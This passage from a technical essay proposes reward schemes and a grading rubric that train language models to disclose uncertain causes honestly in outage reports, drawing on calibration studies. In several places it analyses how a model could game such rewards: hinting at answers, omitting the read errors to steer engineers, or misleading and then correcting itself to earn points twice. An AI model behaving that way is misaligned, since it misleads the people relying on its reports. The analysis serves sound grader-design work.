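or about 0.14 for the disk. The choice of rule matters more for rare causes. If the engineer gives an intruder a 0.01% chance and the model gives one 1%, the Brier gain is only 0.0001, while the logarithmic gain is about 0.036. Neither rule considers how much damage an intruder could do, but developers could multiply the gain by a weight that they set in advance.

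A small penalty for length then discourages the model from repeating what the reader already knows. With the Brier rule and a penalty of 0.01 per cause, mentioning the disk still earns 0.0125 after the penalty. If the engineer had already given the disk an 18% chance, mentioning it would gain only 0.0004 before the penalty, so the model would do better to leave it out. The rule also rewards removing a suspicion. If an engineer who has noticed the read errors gives the disk a 30% chance, a model with good evidence that the real figure is 2% would gain 0.078 before the penalty by saying so.

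In a single outage, though, honest disclosure usually loses points. The disk is not the cause 80% of the time, and the report then loses 0.0375. It gains 0.2625 the other 20% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can erase the difference in size between that loss and gain, so a developer using this reward should leave the division out.

*ComplLLM* (2026), a training method for decision support, comes close to this design. It trains a model to pick out signals from a text for someone who already has a recommendation, and rewards the model in proportion to how much the supported signals add to that recommendation. Before this training, the model learns from examples that use the smallest set of signals with the largest improvement in the best achievable payoff, which discourages padding.

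### Missing priors, missing outcomes and overlapping causes

Graders seldom know what a reader believes, but they can ask. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) tested 30 students on science topics before and after reading about them, and subtracted the accuracy before from the accuracy after. Testing people on every training response would be too slow, so they also built a simulated reader. A language model told only to act like a student was far too accurate and almost never unsure. Letting it answer "I do not know" and having it give probabilities helped a lot, but it still showed more prior knowledge than the real students.

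An error in b doesn't give the model a reason to misstate its probability, because b doesn't depend on the report. But the error can change what the model mentions. When simulated readers are better informed than real ones, the model tends to leave out too much. For example, if the simulated engineer gives the disk 18% and the real one gives it 5%, the grader will measure almost no gain from mentioning the disk, and the length penalty will lead the model to omit something the real engineer needed.

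A similar problem arises when an explanation has several readers. If one engineer gives the disk 5% and another gives it 35%, their average is 20%, and a grader using that average would find no gain from an honest report of 20%. But the report improves each engineer's forecast by 0.0225, so the grader should average the gains instead of the beliefs.

Some outages end before anyone finds the cause, and scoring only the solved ones can distort the model's probabilities. Suppose the disk is at fault in 20% of outages, and engineers always confirm a disk fault when there is one but rule it out in only half of the other cases. The disk will then be at fault in 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or a third, of the outages that the grader can score, and the model will learn to output 33% instead of 20%. Engineers could avoid this by fully investigating a random sample of outages, or by causing faults deliberately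 in a test system. An expert's later estimate could replace the outcome, but the model would then learn to predict the expert's estimates.

Overlapping causes can let a model earn points twice. "A failing disk" and "a storage fault" might each raise the reader's estimate from about 5% to about 20%, and scoring them separately would reward both. Hanson's approach scores each statement against the belief that the previous one produced, so once the reader knows about the disk, the storage fault adds almost nothing. This also stops a model from gaining points by misleading the reader in one message and correcting the error in the next, because the two changes cancel. If causes can combine, as when a bad configuration overloads a disk, the grader needs "both" as a separate outcome.

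Reasons are harder to score than causes. "Someone made the change in a hurry" may be true, but no later event will show how much weight it deserved. The grader can still measure whether it moved the reader's forecast of the cause in the right direction. A reason such as "customers would mind another outage more than a slow repair" is about what matters rather than what happened, so someone has to judge its relevance because no scoring rule can. Human graders who average the strength of an explanation's reasons may still mark it down for including a weak one.

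### Letting a reader do the scoring

A grader doesn't have to score each statement if it can measure how a reader uses the whole explanation. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, had another model summarize them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama to write such summaries. Then a simulated reader used each new paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and Llama's reward was the logarithmic score of that forecast.

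This reward pays for alternatives. Suppose the single-cause report leaves the engineer to divide the remaining 30% equally among six other causes, including the disk. The full report moves the disk from 5% to 20% and leaves 2% for each of the other five. The average logarithmic score improves by

0.2 ln(0.20 / 0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.02 / 0.05),

or about 0.19. Padding is less attractive than under a reward for each claim, because probability given to a long shot has to come from somewhere else.

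Both human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with a model trained for factual accuracy, and their accuracy was similar or better. But Band and colleagues told the readers to ignore what they already knew. Although that makes sense for testing calibration, a reward based on such readers gives a model credit for telling an engineer things that every engineer knows.

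*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler reader, a "listener" model that accepts or rejects a trivia answer. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst result. The researchers hid the answer so that the listener would judge how confident the text sounded. When people took the listener's place after training, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. The model had learned to hedge when unsure, but also to sound authoritative and add details when it was right. This reward gives no credit for mentioning a second possible answer, so it would improve the single-cause report without leading the model to mention the disk.

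Later work includes *LoVeC* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to make a model write numerical confidence scores beside the statements in a long text, because a program can read numbers more easily than phrases. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from real people's decisions.

Shu and colleagues asked people to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post, using an explanation that listed features to look for but gave no verdict. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a small program to predict how people would decide after reading a given explanation. They then trained a Qwen model to write explanations that raised the predicted chance of a correct decision, with a small penalty for length. In a new experiment with 1,277 people, estimated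 accuracy was as follows.

| Explanation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| Untrained model | 51.2% |
| Trained on simulated decisions by a language model | 55.2% |
| Trained on human decisions | 63.8% |

Training on people's preferences between explanations did no better than training on simulated decisions. This is good evidence that the explanations people like differ from the ones that help them decide. The simulated decisions were a poor substitute for people's decisions because the language model making them could often recognize AI text without help. With the original explanations, it was right 76.4% of the time, while people were right 51.3% of the time. Its decisions therefore revealed little about what a person needed to be told.

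The exact reward formula matters here too. Shu and colleagues used the logarithm of the predicted chance of a correct decision. If a model is 70% sure that an AI wrote a post, using the predicted chance itself as the reward would give the highest average reward when the explanation convinces every reader. With the logarithm, the average is highest when the explanation convinces 70% of them. This limits one-sided persuasion, but it doesn't require the explanation to tell each reader about the doubt.

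A model could still earn the reward by hinting at the answer. When a model was trained on human decisions, 81.4% of its explanations for AI-written posts pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. The hints helped because they were usually right. In an outage report, a similar reward might teach the model to leave out the read errors so that more engineers undo the configuration change first. Developers would therefore also have to score the engineer's next decision, such as what to inspect if the errors continue.

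### A rubric for graders

The following rubric is a proposal based on this evidence. Nobody has trained a model with it, and the point values are illustrative. It covers only disclosure, so a developer would add it to whatever already scores the diagnosis and the writing.

Before reading any reports, someone with access to the logs lists what the evidence establishes, what it contradicts, and which causes it supports but does not establish. The certificates from Qin and colleagues are a useful model for this list. The grader then checks each item in the final report against the list.

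| What the grader finds | Points |
|---|---|
| False claim: the evidence contradicts it, or the report invents evidence | −2 |
| Unlabelled guess: the report states as fact something the evidence leaves open | −1 |
| Omitted alternative: a supported cause is missing and could change what the reader does | −0.5 |
| Labelled conjecture without support in the evidence | −0.25 |
| Needless doubt about something the evidence settles | −0.25 |
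| Labelled conjecture with support in the evidence | 0 |

Once engineers have established the cause of an outage, the grader adds five times the Brier gain for each probability in the report. The average scores below for the four outage reports assume that the reader starts at 40% for the configuration and 5% for the disk. The vague report gives no probabilities, so the grader adds nothing to its score.

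| Report | Disclosure | Forecast gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| Single-cause | −0.5 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Vague | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Flat | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Answering "I don't know" would score −1 for omitting both causes. On the disclosure points alone, the model should name a cause if it puts the chance that the evidence supports that cause above one in three. At exactly one in three, the expected deductions for naming and omitting it are equal. The disk is well above that threshold because of the read errors, although it probably didn't cause the outage.

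Keeping false claims separate from guesses matters because factuality graders often treat unsettled claims as errors. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) makes a similar separation. It gives a flat −1 to any stretch of a forecaster's work that contains a fabricated fact or an invalid probability, and otherwise uses the rubric score. This stops a model from offsetting a fabrication with good work elsewhere. A flat penalty would be risky in a long report with an unreliable grader. If the grader wrongly rejected 13% of true claims, a report with twenty true claims would have about a 94% chance of at least one rejection. The penalty is safer for errors that a program can detect, such as quoting a log line that doesn't exist.

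The grader should read only the final report, since penalties on written reasoning can damage the work or hide problems. Developers can state the rubric in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues do with open rubrics. Developers can also randomly drop groups of related criteria during training, and regularly ask judges who haven't seen the rubric whether the reports are getting better.

The list of supported causes will be incomplete, so if a report cites evidence that the list's writer missed, the grader should add the cause instead of deducting points. The grader also has to guard against confident denials that lack evidence. An early certificate from Qin and colleagues accepted "no" as the answer to whether vitamin D reduces mortality, although the evidence was insufficient either way. They corrected it to reject an unsupported "yes" as well as an unsupported "no". Similarly, "the disk did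 not cause the outage" should count as an unlabelled guess until someone has checked the disk.
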